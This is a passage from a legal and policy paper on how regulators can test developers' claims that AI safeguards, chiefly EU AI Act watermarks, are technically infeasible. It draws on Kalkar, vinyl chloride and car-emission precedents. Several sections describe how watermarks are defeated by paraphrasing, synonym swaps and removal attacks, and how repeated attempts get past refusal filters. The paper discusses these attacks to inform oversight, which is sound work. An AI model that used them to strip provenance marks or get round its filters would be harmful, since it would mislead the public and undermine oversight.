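A hypothetical example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a safeguard costs €2 million a year and lowers the annual chance of a harm that would cause €500 million of damage by 0.2 percentage points. The expected benefit is 0.002 × €500 million, or €1 million a year, so the safeguard costs twice as much as it is worth. If the developer puts the reduction at only 0.02 points, the expected benefit falls to €100,000 a year, and the safeguard costs 20 times as much as it is worth.

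| Legal test | Reduction of 0.2 points (ratio 2) | Reduction of 0.02 points (ratio 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost may not exceed benefit | Not required | Not required |
| Cost may be up to three times the benefit | Required | Not required |
| Cost does not count | Required | Required |

With the larger reduction, the three tests give different results for the same safeguard, even though nobody disputes the engineering. Plain cost-benefit analysis lets the developer leave it out, while a disproportion limit of 3 and a test that ignores cost both require it.

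Even under a limit of 3, a developer can escape the requirement with a low enough estimate. The safeguard stops being compulsory once the estimated reduction falls below about 0.13 points, because the benefit is then less than a third of the cost. A limit of 10 would lower that threshold to 0.04, which would still excuse a developer whose estimate was 0.02.

Officials cannot learn from experience which estimate is right. On average, a reduction of 0.2 percentage points would prevent one such harm in 500 years, and a reduction of 0.02 points would prevent one in 5,000 years. Both figures therefore have to come from tests, models and expert judgement, most of which the developer supplies. With open weighing, officials would know which number to challenge, but someone would still need the skill and access to challenge it.

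### Kalkar and the idea of a floor

German nuclear law offers a standard under which neither cost nor technical infeasibility excuses an unsafe product. In December 1972 the authorities issued the first partial construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. This type of reactor produces plutonium as it runs. A man who owned a farm within a mile of the site sued. The court hearing his appeal thought that parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous technology, and it referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court.

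The Atomic Energy Act allowed a permit only if the operator took every precaution that was necessary in the light of existing science and technology. The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) upheld this wording and compared three ways in which a law can refer to technical knowledge:

- *Generally recognised technical rules.* Authorities and courts need only find out what most practitioners think, but the rules lag behind new technology.
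- *The state of the art.* This avoids the lag because a method does not need general recognition, but officials and judges find it harder to establish the facts.
- *Existing scientific knowledge and technology.* This is the most demanding of the three, and the one the Atomic Energy Act used.

The Commission's guidelines on AI marking use the second term, but define it partly by what practitioners accept as good practice. This puts the marking rules close to the first term, which is the least demanding.

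The German judgment (BVerfGE 49, 89) also requires the authority to refuse a permit if engineers cannot yet achieve the precaution that current science considers necessary. What is currently technically feasible therefore does not limit the precaution that the law requires. The best-known English translation is abridged and leaves this passage out.

Such a rule would reverse the effect of a claim of infeasibility under Article 50(2). If a company's watermark fell below the necessary level, convincing officials that no better one was possible would show that its generator could not be sold. Developers would therefore gain nothing by understating what was technically feasible. They would have a reason to exaggerate how well their existing safeguards worked, but outsiders can check that more easily than whether better safeguards are possible.

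The EU already has a few rules of this kind. Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, and the ban on non-consensual sexual images is probably another example. But Article 9 does not define "acceptable", and a developer that decides for itself can set the minimum at whatever level its product has reached.

Kalkar does not support a fixed numerical floor either. The court thought that rigid rules would impede both technical progress and the protection of rights, so it accepted some legal uncertainty to let the rules keep up with science. The authority could license a plant even if an accident remained possible, as long as the probability was as low as possible, with a lower probability required for graver kinds of harm.

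Marburger (1981), in *Das technische Risiko als Rechtsproblem*, agreed that the constitution gives nobody a right to a life without technical risk. He reasoned from the state's duty to protect life that it must not allow new technologies until their risks are sufficiently controllable, a rule close to the court's. But he rejected many lawyers' view that cost never matters to safety. If safety rules make an energy supply uneconomic, for example, people may suffer from the lack of energy. He argued that everyone who sets a safety level accepts some deaths, and that concealing this would be dishonest.

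Other German lawyers had proposed a threshold. Above it, a risk counts as a danger, and the operator must prevent it whatever the cost. Below it, the operator only has to take precautions whose cost is proportionate. Marburger accepted this for clear cases but objected that danger and risk differ only in degree, so the threshold is uncertain in the cases people will argue about.

The two reforms overlap, because ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") also rules out some risks, however much money a company would save by accepting them. A law could therefore set a minimum standard for the gravest risks and, above that minimum, openly weigh further reductions in risk against their cost. For marking AI-generated pictures, the minimum might be that a detector must find the mark in 80 of every 100 pictures after cropping and compression. A company that met it would then have to justify not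 doing better.

Someone has to choose the figure of 80. A floor that no method can reach would ban image generators, perhaps unintentionally, and one that the weakest product on the market already reaches would change nothing. To avoid both mistakes, a legislature has to find out what is feasible, and it will probably ask the developers. The floor still helps, because officials can investigate once for the whole industry, with evidence from rival companies, instead of starting again in every dispute.

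A legislature could also set the floor by the harm alone and accept that some products will have to wait until they meet it. This Kalkar approach makes more sense for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon than for holiday pictures without a watermark. But the probability of a rare catastrophe is harder to measure than the survival of a watermark. The licensing authority for a reactor could examine a physical design whose behaviour engineers partly understood. The developer of a frontier model, however, could replace the claim that nothing better is feasible with the claim that the risk is below the limit, and outsiders might find that just as hard to check.

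### Who may settle the question of cost

The figures in the safeguard example differ in kind. Accountants and engineers can check the €2 million by looking at invoices and measuring how much the safeguard slows the product down. The 0.2 points are a technical estimate, though the evidence for them is poor. The €500 million includes a moral judgement if the harm involves deaths, because someone has to put a price on those deaths. The limit of 3 is a political choice about how much more than the expected damage a company should have to spend on protecting other people.

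An independent verifier can investigate the cost and the technical estimate without deciding what a life is worth or how much disproportion to allow. To that extent, the cost question can be separated from the technical ones, and this would be easier if verifiers avoided the word "feasible" in their findings. A verifier that calls a heavier watermark infeasible because it spoils the pictures has made a trade-off on the public's behalf. It could instead report that the watermark survives cropping and leaves visible marks on one picture in ten, and let someone else decide whether that damage is acceptable.

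The separation fails when the technical evidence is weak. If the evidence supports any figure between 0.02 and 0.2 points, a verifier who picks one also decides whether the safeguard is required. The law could prevent this by requiring the verifier to report the whole range and specifying which end to use. A legislature that wanted precaution would choose 0.2, and the developer would have to install the safeguard unless it could produce better evidence.

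This kind of calculation does not work for some harms. Teichmann observes that the AI Act sets no numerical limit for discrimination or intrusion into privacy, and that balancing such harms against a system's benefits takes political and ethical judgement. The Act leaves standards bodies and regulators to work out acceptable levels over time. Fraser and Bello y Villarino doubt that standards bodies are suited to this, because these bodies are dominated by technology insiders and have little experience with human rights.

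The European Commission wrote in 2000 that judging acceptable risk is "an eminently political responsibility". The judges in the Kalkar case had similarly held that parliament had to make the basic decision to allow nuclear power, that the executive had to assess each plant's risks and adjust the safety measures, and that the courts were not to substitute their own view where no legal criteria existed. The Federal Administrative Court applied this in 1985 to the planned reactor at Wyhl, holding that judges may not replace the executive's assessment of scientific disputes with their own. An administrative court still cited the Wyhl ruling in a 2008 letter, which is quoted in a pleading against the Biblis nuclear plant published by the anti-nuclear doctors' association IPPNW.

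Politics also decided the fate of the Kalkar reactor. In *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*, a history from the nuclear research centre where the project began, Marth recounts that the builders finished the reactor in 1985 after repeated political interventions. By then the party governing the state had turned against nuclear power. The reactor never went into operation, although the Constitutional Court had upheld the law under which it was licensed.

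By this reasoning, a private body should not set the limit. The developer has the weakest claim, because it keeps whatever money a lenient limit saves. Licensed verifiers have no mandate from voters either, yet the FRONTIER Act would have them decide whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In the EU, the legislature could set the limit, or the Commission could do so in common specifications after hearing from the people affected, as Fraser and Bello y Villarino suggested. Elected bodies can be slow, and companies lobby them heavily, but a voter who thinks a limit of 3 is too lenient can at least find out who chose it and vote against them.

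Even a legitimate limit is of little use if the developer alone estimates the figure it applies to. In the example, parliament could set the limit at 3 after a year of public hearings, and the developer could still leave out the safeguard by writing 0.02 where an independent engineer would have written 0.2.

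## Whether outsiders can establish what is feasible, tested on AI watermarking

An independent engineer who thinks the developer should have written 0.2 needs a way to check whether that was feasible. Watermarking is a good test of whether outsiders can do this, because the words "technically feasible" apply to it directly and academics have spent years trying to break watermarks. If outsiders cannot establish what is feasible for watermarking, they are unlikely to do so for safeguards inside a frontier model.

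### How a text watermark works

An image watermark can be hidden in small changes to the pixels, but a watermark in plain text has to be in the choice of words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. In a simple scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published in 2023, a secret key divides the vocabulary into favoured tokens and the rest, and the software makes the favoured ones slightly more likely. The division changes with the preceding text, so the model does not keep repeating the same words.

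Anyone with the key can recreate these divisions and count the favoured tokens in a text. The detector then calculates

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

where G is the number of favoured tokens, T is the length of the text in tokens, and γ is the share of favoured tokens to expect in text without the watermark. The result says how many standard deviations the count lies above that expectation. Suppose γ is 0.5 and the detector reports a watermark when z exceeds 4. In a text of 200 tokens, chance alone would produce about 100 favoured ones, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1.

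| Text | Favoured tokens | Expected by chance | z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, as generated | 130 | 100 | 4.24 | Detected |
| 200 tokens, after paraphrasing | 110 | 100 | 1.41 | Missed |
| 25 tokens, as generated | 20 | 12.5 | 3.0 | Missed |

Paraphrasing weakens the watermark because the new words come from someone without the key, so only about half of them will be favoured tokens. The detector misses the 25-token text, even though it has the highest share of favoured tokens (80%), because 20 out of 25 is more likely to occur by chance than 130 out of 200.

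The threshold of 4 is a choice. It would wrongly flag roughly one unmarked text in 30,000. A threshold of 2.33 would catch the 25-token text as well, but it would wrongly flag one unmarked text in 100. A university that checked 10,000 essays written without AI would then falsely accuse about 100 students, but with a threshold of 4 it would probably accuse none. A developer's claim that a text is too short to mark therefore depends partly on engineering and partly on how many false accusations people should accept.

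Some text is hard to watermark, however long it is. If a sum has only one correct answer, the model has no choice of token for the watermarking key to influence.

### What a tester needs

The watermarks now in use are more elaborate, but they depend on a key in the same way. OpenAI's detector for ChatGPT text needs only the text and the secret key, according to Business Today's *OpenAI plans to watermark ChatGPT and Codex text output in EU*. For the simple scheme, the inputs divide up like this:

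| Input | What it is for | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Generated text | Material for the test | Anyone with an account |
| Length, T | The formula | Anyone, at least roughly |
| Expected share γ and threshold | The formula and the verdict | The developer, unless it publishes them |
| Key, and so the count G | The formula | The developer |
| The detector's verdict | Measuring how often the mark survives | Whoever the developer admits |
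| Control over the strength of the mark | Finding out whether a stronger one would work | The developer |

An outsider without the key cannot calculate z, but can still test the detector if given access to it. The tester generates 1,000 passages, edits them all in the same way, submits them and counts how many are flagged. If the detector flags 660, the true detection rate is very likely within three percentage points of 66%. Submitting another 1,000 passages by human writers gives a rough false-alarm rate. Together, these tests fully establish how well the detector performs on that kind of edit, without the developer disclosing any secrets.

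So far hardly anyone outside the companies has been able to run this test on text. Anthropic had not yet published its detection tools when it announced in August that it would mark the output of its Claude models (Search Engine Journal, *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code*). OpenAI followed in October with a method called textGrain and opened its detector only to researchers and expert organisations it approves.

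The available numbers are therefore OpenAI's own, as reported in *Textele scrise cu ChatGPT vor avea un watermark invizibil*, a Romanian news report by Antena 3. With a target of 1% false alarms, the detector recognised about 80% of 200-token passages and about 95% of 400-token passages on subjects such as psychology, but did much worse on mathematics. In a test on 400-token passages, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms lowered the detection rate from about 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% lowered it to 17%.

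OpenAI deserves credit for publishing such unflattering results, but a developer can benefit from them under a feasibility qualifier, because 17% is lawful if no one can do better. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations and gives this as a reason for introducing it in phases. The company also says that textGrain matched or outperformed the other methods it tested, including Google's, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI is adding watermarks to ChatGPT text in the EU*. A regulator would want to see that comparison most, but so far it comes from OpenAI, which has a stake in the result.

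OpenAI also plans to release the technology as open source. Outsiders could then choose their own key, run the method on an openly available model and vary the strength of the mark. They would learn what the method can do, though not how ChatGPT is configured.

### What outsiders found in 50 image generators

Outsiders have already done a good deal of testing on image generators without developers' help. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 widely used ones before the EU's marking duty applied. Ten came from companies that run their own models, 15 used another company's model through a paid interface, 10 ran on Hugging Face, and 15 were products sold under their own brand without naming the model behind them.

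The researchers made at least two pictures with each system. One prompt was "A PhD student" and the other asked for an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then read the documentation and any available code, inspected the metadata and ran every detector they could find.

They found a machine-readable mark in 19 of the 50 systems, or 38%. Eight of the ten systems from companies with their own models had one, compared with 11 of the other 40. Twelve systems used easily stripped metadata. Only eight used an invisible watermark, and five of those left some of their pictures unmarked.

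The study needed only ordinary accounts and public software, but this also limited what it could find. The researchers could check for only two kinds of invisible watermark, Google's and an open-source one that Stability AI and Black Forest Labs use, because no other developer had published a detector. A system with a secret, undocumented watermark would have counted as unmarked. Some systems had no download button, and saving their images another way may have destroyed the metadata. The researchers also did not crop or compress the images, so the study does not show whether the markings would survive such changes.

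The study's most useful evidence on availability comes from comparing systems that run on the same model. Many products built on models from Stability AI and Black Forest Labs had no trace of the watermark that these developers supply, while a few others had it. The architecture can hardly explain that difference; somebody had left the watermark out or switched it off.

Rijsbosch and colleagues suspect that incentives explain low adoption more than engineering does. Large companies may mark their pictures to keep them out of their own training data and off their own platforms. Only nine of the 50 systems put a visible label on pictures. The researchers attribute this to the label's effect on users, since it is cheap and easy to add. Five of the nine let users remove the label, in some cases by paying for a subscription. Low adoption among companies that are free to choose is thus poor evidence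 that a safeguard is infeasible.

### Attacks and what they prove

In 2023 Hanlin Zhang and colleagues argued in *Watermarks in the Sand* that no watermark can withstand every attacker. Their proof assumes that the attacker can tell whether a text or picture is still good, and can make small random changes that often leave it good. After enough such changes, the attacker has a version of equal quality without the mark. The researchers needed no developer's cooperation to establish this.

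The proof limits what officials can demand against a determined attacker, and a developer could cite it to argue that robust marking is infeasible. But it is irrelevant to whether the image company's watermark should survive cropping, because Article 50(2) does not require a mark that nobody can remove, and most people who crop a picture are not trying to defeat a detector.

A year later, in 2024, Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text in *Nature*. The company had compared users' ratings of nearly 20 million Gemini chatbot answers, with and without the watermark, and found no meaningful difference. It released the code, and others have since built on it. Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, according to the South African trade site IT-Online. The industry went ahead with marking text despite the impossibility result, though that result may well have lowered expectations of how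 long a watermark survives.

Image watermarks have fared badly against deliberate removal. In 2025 Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo reported an attack, UnMarker, that works without access to the detector. The most resistant watermark they attacked remained detectable in only 43% of pictures. The same year, the winners of a watermark-removal contest at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference reported erasing 95.7% of the marks with almost no visible damage. Both results mainly concern watermarks from the research literature, so a company's own watermark might do better or worse.

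Such attacks can refute a developer's claim that its watermark is robust, but they are little help against a developer who admits its watermark is weak and says nothing better exists. If anything, they support that developer's case, because each watermark that an attack defeats is one fewer that officials can cite as a better alternative.

### Rivals as evidence of availability

Officials can look for a stronger watermark in other developers' products, without anyone having to hand over a key or a model. In the invented dispute, they could make 500 pictures with the image company's generator and 500 with each of three rivals' generators, crop and compress them all in the same way, and run each set through the detector for its watermark. If the image company's watermark survives in 40% of pictures and a rival's in 90%, the company will find it hard to defend the claim that no stronger watermark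 is feasible.

The company could still raise several objections, and officials can test most of them. It could say that the rival's detector reports watermarks too readily, which officials could check by running the detector on ordinary photographs. It could say that the rival's pictures look worse, which a panel of viewers could judge without knowing which company made each picture. The objection that the rival uses a different kind of model is harder to rebut, but it fails if another product built on the company's model carries the stronger watermark, as in the 2025 study, or if a watermark added to finished pictures would be strong enough.

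For text, the argument from architecture looks weaker than it did a year ago. The machine-learning researcher Raschka notes that Claude's watermark works during generation and requires no retraining. Anthropic has been adding it to models released before August 2026. In its list of marked models, Anthropic warns that Claude Sonnet 4.6 may not carry the mark reliably when customers change certain settings that control how the model picks its words. This is a real limit that depends on one system's configuration, and outsiders know about it because the developer told them.

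A comparison with rivals does not reveal a better watermark that a company has withheld. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had kept a text watermark ready for about a year without releasing it, partly because it feared losing users. During that year, an outsider comparing the chatbots on sale could easily have concluded that OpenAI had no watermark to release.

Testing rival companies' watermarks also takes a lot of manual work. IPTC, which sets metadata standards for news media, describes fact-checkers uploading a picture to one company's checking tool after another. Under the code of practice on marking, signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, which should make large comparisons much easier.

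Somebody still has to run them. In Sweden the job went to the telecoms regulator, PTS, but Dagens PS's *2 december* reports that PTS's mandate expires on 31 December 2026, 29 days after the grace period for older systems ends. The instructions for the agency that absorbs PTS do not mention supervision under the AI Act.

### Whether marking is too expensive

Anthropic has removed one common objection to marking text. Its *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) denies that the watermark has any practical impact on quality. Anthropic also says that the watermark needs no extra tokens and so does not make Claude more expensive to use, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*. After these public statements, Anthropic could hardly object on grounds of cost, and a rival that did would have to explain why its own case was different.

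Kalina Bontcheva, a professor of text analytics, told Euractiv that watermarking makes writing worse only in very short texts, and Dino Pedreschi agreed. Both had helped to write the code of practice, Bontcheva as chair of the group on marking and Pedreschi as her vice-chair. They were answering critics who think a watermark must make writing worse because it interferes with the choice of words.

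Outsiders can test for themselves whether watermarking affects the quality of some OpenAI models' answers. OpenAI leaves the watermark off by default for customers who build on its models, but lets them switch it on for some models. Anyone with a paid account can therefore run the same 500 prompts with and without the watermark and ask readers which answers they prefer. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) says Claude's text will be watermarked worldwide, so customers may have no unmarked version of a new Claude model to compare.

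Watermarking also has drawbacks for users. Axios gives the example of a press officer who writes a press release and has Claude tidy it up. The result may carry an AI watermark even though a person wrote it. A stronger watermark would probably make this happen more often. A tester can count how often it happens but cannot say how much it matters.

The image company's objection that a stronger watermark would spoil its pictures is harder for outsiders to check. Testers would have to increase the watermark's strength step by step and look at the results, which they can't do unless the company gives them access to the controls. This is a modest request, because the company wouldn't have to share the model's weights or the key. A test page where testers can set the strength from 1 to 10 would be enough.

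### What the code of practice settled

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) answers several feasibility questions for the whole industry. The Commission published it on 10 June and judged it adequate on 8 July, according to ChannelNews' *AI Act : comment l'article 50 impose le marquage des contenus générés*.

Its central finding is that no single technique currently meets all the legal requirements for most content. Signatories must therefore put two layers of marking on pictures, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs. One is metadata with a digital signature, which reveals tampering, and the other is an invisible watermark, which is harder to remove. A developer may use a single technique instead if it can prove to the authorities that it works at least as well.

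The code makes two exceptions. The first is for text. Text in a chat window or on a web page cannot carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough, and text under 200 tokens (about 150 words) needs no mark. The drafters expect the 200-token limit to fall as methods improve. The second exception, as in the Commission's guidelines, allows closed physical products a single layer of marking.

The drafters also made forensic detection optional because they did not consider it mature enough. This technique looks for traces of AI in content that has lost its mark. Signatories can also choose whether to log everything their systems produce, but a log cannot replace a mark.

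For robustness, the code lists ordinary alterations that a mark should withstand, including cropping, recompression, screenshots, replacement of words with synonyms, paraphrasing, and translation into another language and back. If the image company has signed the code, it can no longer say that cropping is an unreasonable test. But signatories' marks have to withstand these alterations only "to the extent technically feasible", which repeats the qualifier the code was supposed to clarify, and the code does not say in what share of cases a mark must survive.

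In OpenAI's results, textGrain drops to 17% when a user replaces a quarter of the words with synonyms. Synonym swapping is on the list, but nobody can tell from the code whether 17% is good enough.

Common benchmarks could settle what is technically feasible, but none exist yet. Until the AI Office endorses some, signatories test their own marks against internal benchmarks and industry practice, and authorities may review the results. Involving independent experts, for instance to attack the mark, is optional. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, expects much to depend on how authorities judge compliance in practice.

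The code gives outsiders the tool they most need, a free detector. Signatories must offer it to the public if the public may see the content, and must give authorities, journalists and independent researchers unlimited use. For watermarks in plain text, they may restrict access to verified experts because the results can mislead. OpenAI's approval procedure fits this exception as long as it does not turn away researchers who expect to find problems.

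### Who wrote it

Developers helped write the code but did not control it. According to the European Commission, the participants answered a public call and included companies that build generative AI, marking specialists, civil society organisations and academics. Independent chairs led the work, and the AI Office organised it. The AI Office also commissioned expert studies of existing marking techniques, so the drafters did not have to rely only on what developers told them.

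Some changes between the drafts suit developers. The law firm Slaughter and May observes that the first draft placed firm duties on companies that supply models to others, while the final text only encourages them to build in a watermark. Rijsbosch and colleagues had recommended the opposite. They found that marks often vanish between the model's developer and the app, and wanted the few companies that make the models to be responsible. However, the drafters had a legal reason for the change, because Article 50 applies only to systems, not models.

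Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), another law firm's comparison, lists further concessions. The second draft required a watermark that anybody can read, which later became one option among several. But the drafters also tightened the duty to make detectors work together and gave it a deadline. If developers had simply got their way, the drafters would probably have dropped that duty too.

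The limit of 200 tokens is the clearest case of developers' influence. Bontcheva said that the drafters had discussed it with major providers, who knew best how their methods performed on short texts. The limit is plausible, since OpenAI's later figure of 80% detection at 200 tokens, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, suggests a watermark that works tolerably at that length, at least on easy subjects. But the same figure could equally support a limit of 150 or 300, depending on how many misses and false alarms one accepts. The providers' expertise in detection rates gives them no special standing to decide how many short texts should go unmarked.

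When the Commission's list of signatories to the section on marking had 95 names, it included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Midjourney, xAI or Stability AI. Those last three all had some form of marking in the 2025 study. As non-signatories, they have to justify their own methods, and the signatories' methods are an obvious standard of comparison.

### From watermarks to safeguards inside frontier models

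Outsiders with an account and a detector can establish how well a watermark performs. They can often show that a better one is available, by pointing to a rival watermark or by running a published method on an open model, but they cannot show that the best known watermark is the best possible. They can also measure much of the loss of quality if the developer lets them switch the watermark on and off. None of this requires the model's weights. However, checking a developer's claim that it tried a stronger method and failed requires access to the company's records or engineers.

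Safeguards inside a frontier model are harder to test than watermarks, even with the same access. A tester who generated a passage with ChatGPT knows that the detector should recognise it. A tester who gets a model to answer a question about pathogens has to decide whether the answer would help someone make a weapon, and few people are qualified to judge that. Nobody can list all the ways of asking a forbidden question, whereas the code's drafters could list the usual ways of altering a picture.

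The acceptable failure rate also differs. A watermark that survives in 95% of pictures is very useful, but a refusal filter that stops 95% of attempts gives a user who tries 20 times a 64% chance of getting through at least once, if each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, a tester would need to see about 30,000 attempts in a row fail, and the result would hold only for the kinds of attempt in the sample.

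Comparison with rivals carries over better. If two models can do equally dangerous things, and one resists a set of attacks that defeats the other without refusing more harmless questions, the second model's developer should have to explain the difference. But it is hard to check that two models are equally dangerous. A model may give no useful answer about pathogens because its filter is good or because it knows little about them, and outsiders can't always tell which. There are also far fewer frontier developers than image generators, and these developers have security reasons not to publish how their filters work. An outsider would need both companies' cooperation to try a rival's filter on the developer's own model, whereas anyone can run the equivalent test with an open-source watermark.

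## How earlier claims of infeasibility turned out

Officials who cannot test a developer's claim of infeasibility must decide how much to believe it. Companies in older industries have often made such claims, and regulators have sometimes overridden them. The results in those cases show whether the companies were right.

### Vinyl chloride

Vinyl chloride is a gas used to make PVC, the plastic in pipes and flooring. In January 1974 the manufacturer Goodrich reported that workers from its PVC plant in Louisville had died of a very rare liver cancer. The industry's limit for the gas in workplace air was then 500 parts per million (ppm). By October the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit to 1 ppm, averaged over eight hours.

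The manufacturers sued, arguing that engineering could never bring their plants down to 1 ppm. Foster D. Snell, a consultant hired by the Labor Department, largely agreed with them. Snell thought average levels below 2–5 ppm were uncertain or infeasible for plants making the gas, and below 10–15 ppm for plants making PVC. It estimated that the price of the gas would rise from 7.41 to 7.69 cents a pound at 2–5 ppm, but to 12.71 cents at the lowest detectable level. Snell was independent of the manufacturers, but it had gathered most of its information by visiting them.

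OSHA had no better evidence. It conceded that no plant had reached 1 ppm and that everyone's projections were "essentially conjectural", including the unions' projection that the limit was attainable. But it could point to a downward trend at Goodrich, which had cut average exposure in several PVC plants from 35–40 ppm to 12–13 ppm within months.

Clark (1975), writing for a federal appeals court in *Society of the Plastics Industry v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration*, upheld the vinyl chloride limit. He noted that companies had also called an emergency limit of 50 ppm impossible, then made vast improvements within weeks. He held that OSHA may issue "technology-forcing" standards, which require companies to develop new technology. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld*, the court dealt "almost cursorily" with whether the industry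 could comply. It could do so because the rule let workers wear respirators wherever engineering could not meet the limit.

The industry complied within 18 months, although the rule allowed seven years, according to *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Compliance cost $228–278 million, about a quarter of the $1 billion the consultant had estimated. Companies mostly used methods that OSHA had discussed beforehand, such as sealing leaks, improving ventilation and automating the process. They also introduced a "stripping" process that OSHA had not foreseen, which improved production and earned its developers licence fees. NIOSH, the government's research institute for workplace safety, later summarised the controls that had proved effective in PVC plants.

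The companies had denied that engineering could bring every job down to 1 ppm. Compliance alone does not prove them wrong, because the rule also accepted respirators. But the study attributes much of the fall in exposure to the engineering measures, and the predictions of ruin were wrong.

### Car emissions

In 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut emissions of hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by 90% in their 1975 models. The law allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to suspend the limits for one year if, among other conditions, a company established that effective technology was not available. Ford, General Motors, Chrysler and International Harvester applied for a suspension, and the EPA refused them in May 1972.

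The EPA had some reason to be suspicious, because in 1969 the Justice Department had accused the four largest carmakers of conspiring to delay emission controls. But the companies' test results supported their claim. Carmakers and their suppliers had run 500 test cars, and only one met the limits. None had covered 50,000 miles, the distance over which a car had to comply.

The EPA therefore had to predict what the cars would emit at 50,000 miles. It took the emissions at 4,000 miles and multiplied them by a deterioration factor:

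emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

For Ford's cars, the EPA used average deterioration factors of 0.80 for hydrocarbons and 0.83 for carbon monoxide, which implied that the cars would become cleaner with age. The National Academy of Sciences, which Congress had asked to study the question independently, used 2.5. If a car emits 0.30 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles, multiplying by the EPA's factor gives 0.24 grams, which is within the limit of 0.41, while multiplying by the Academy's gives 0.75, almost twice the limit. General Motors had hardly tested the best type of catalyst, so the EPA assumed that one tested mainly on Fords would work equally well on General Motors cars.

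The Academy concluded that the necessary technology was not yet available. It added that the larger manufacturers might still qualify if, for example, drivers could buy low-lead fuel and replace the catalyst.

Writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, Leventhal (1973) ruled for the companies on this record in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*. He divided the burden of proof according to who knew what. The companies had to produce the test data because they held them, and they had done so. The EPA then had to show that its prediction method was reliable, because the method was its own. The court found too many unexplained assumptions in that method and sent the case back to the EPA.

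Leventhal also compared the harm that each possible mistake could do. A needless suspension would do little environmental damage, because the 1974 limits had already cut hydrocarbons by 80% and carbon monoxide by 69% compared with uncontrolled cars. A mistaken refusal could put many people out of work. If the EPA then relaxed the limits at the last minute, it would hurt Ford most, because Ford was ahead of its rivals and would already have equipped its factories for a standard they escaped.

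This reasoning can be put into a formula. Let p be the probability that a safeguard is feasible, A the cost of requiring one that turns out to be infeasible, and B the cost of failing to require one that was feasible. Requiring it has the lower expected cost when (1 − p)A is less than pB, which means when

p > A / (A + B)

If wrongly insisting on a safeguard would do three times as much harm as wrongly excusing the developer, the regulator should be at least 75% sure the safeguard is feasible before it insists. If wrongly excusing the developer would do nine times as much harm as wrongly insisting, 10% is enough. For watermarks, a threshold near the middle seems reasonable, because a developer that cannot strengthen its watermark may have to withdraw its image generator, and people may be deceived if a regulator wrongly excuses it. For a safeguard against biological weapons, wrongly excusing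 the developer may do so much harm that the law should insist even when feasibility looks doubtful.

Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed that the case should go back, but thought that judges should not assess deterioration factors. He would have required the EPA to open its method to challenge and to limited cross-examination before it decided. With that procedure, a court that cannot judge the engineering can at least make sure that informed opponents have challenged it.

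In April 1973 the EPA granted the suspension and set interim limits stricter than the 1974 limits. Most 1975-model American cars had catalytic converters. But Congress and the EPA postponed the full limits again, until 1980 for hydrocarbons and 1981 for carbon monoxide. Whether the American companies could have met the full limits in 1975 remains unknown, because the suspension removed the requirement.

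Honda had developed an engine that burned fuel more cleanly, and a small car with this engine met the 1975 emission limits in EPA tests in late 1972. Honda then rebuilt the engine of a big American car, a Chevrolet Impala, on the same principle, and in 1973 that car also met the limits in an EPA test, at low mileage. The American companies had billions of dollars invested in the conventional engine and had worked mainly on devices to clean its exhaust. Their claim that the limits were infeasible was much stronger for the engine they had chosen than for cars in general.

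### Cellulosic biofuel

Regulators can also be too hopeful. In 2007 Congress required American refiners to use rising amounts of cellulosic biofuel, made from wood, straw and other inedible plant matter. Hardly anyone made it commercially at the time. The law set the 2012 requirement at 500 million gallons, but the EPA had to lower the figure each year if it projected that less would be available.

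The EPA projected that the industry would produce about 5 million gallons of qualifying fuel in 2010 and about 6 million in 2011. The industry produced none in either year, so refiners had to buy credits from the government instead. The EPA still projected 8.65 million gallons for 2012, more than the 6.9 million that the government's energy statisticians had estimated. It got most of its information about planned plants from the companies that hoped to build them, which wanted a high figure.

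The American Petroleum Institute, which represents refiners, challenged the 2012 figure, and the appeals court in Washington struck it down in *API v. EPA* (2013). As the challenger, the institute had to show that the EPA had acted unlawfully. It did so largely by citing the agency's own statement that it wanted its projection to encourage the new industry. The court held that the statute called for a neutral estimate. Actual production in 2012 was about 20,000 gallons, or 0.2% of the projection.

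The court also rejected technology-forcing as a justification for the figure, because the biofuel rule fined refiners when other companies failed to build their plants. A strict emission limit, by contrast, puts pressure on the carmaker, which can design a cleaner car. In AI, a developer that trains its own model resembles the carmaker. A start-up that runs its image generator on someone else's model is closer to the refiner, at least for watermarks that can be added only during generation.

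### The typical-firm test

US workplace safety law requires limits on toxic substances that protect workers "to the extent feasible". OSHA read this as requiring the lowest limit that is technologically and economically feasible, without weighing costs against benefits (Environmental Law Reporter, 1981). The Supreme Court approved that reading in a 1981 case about cotton dust, holding that "feasible" means capable of being done.

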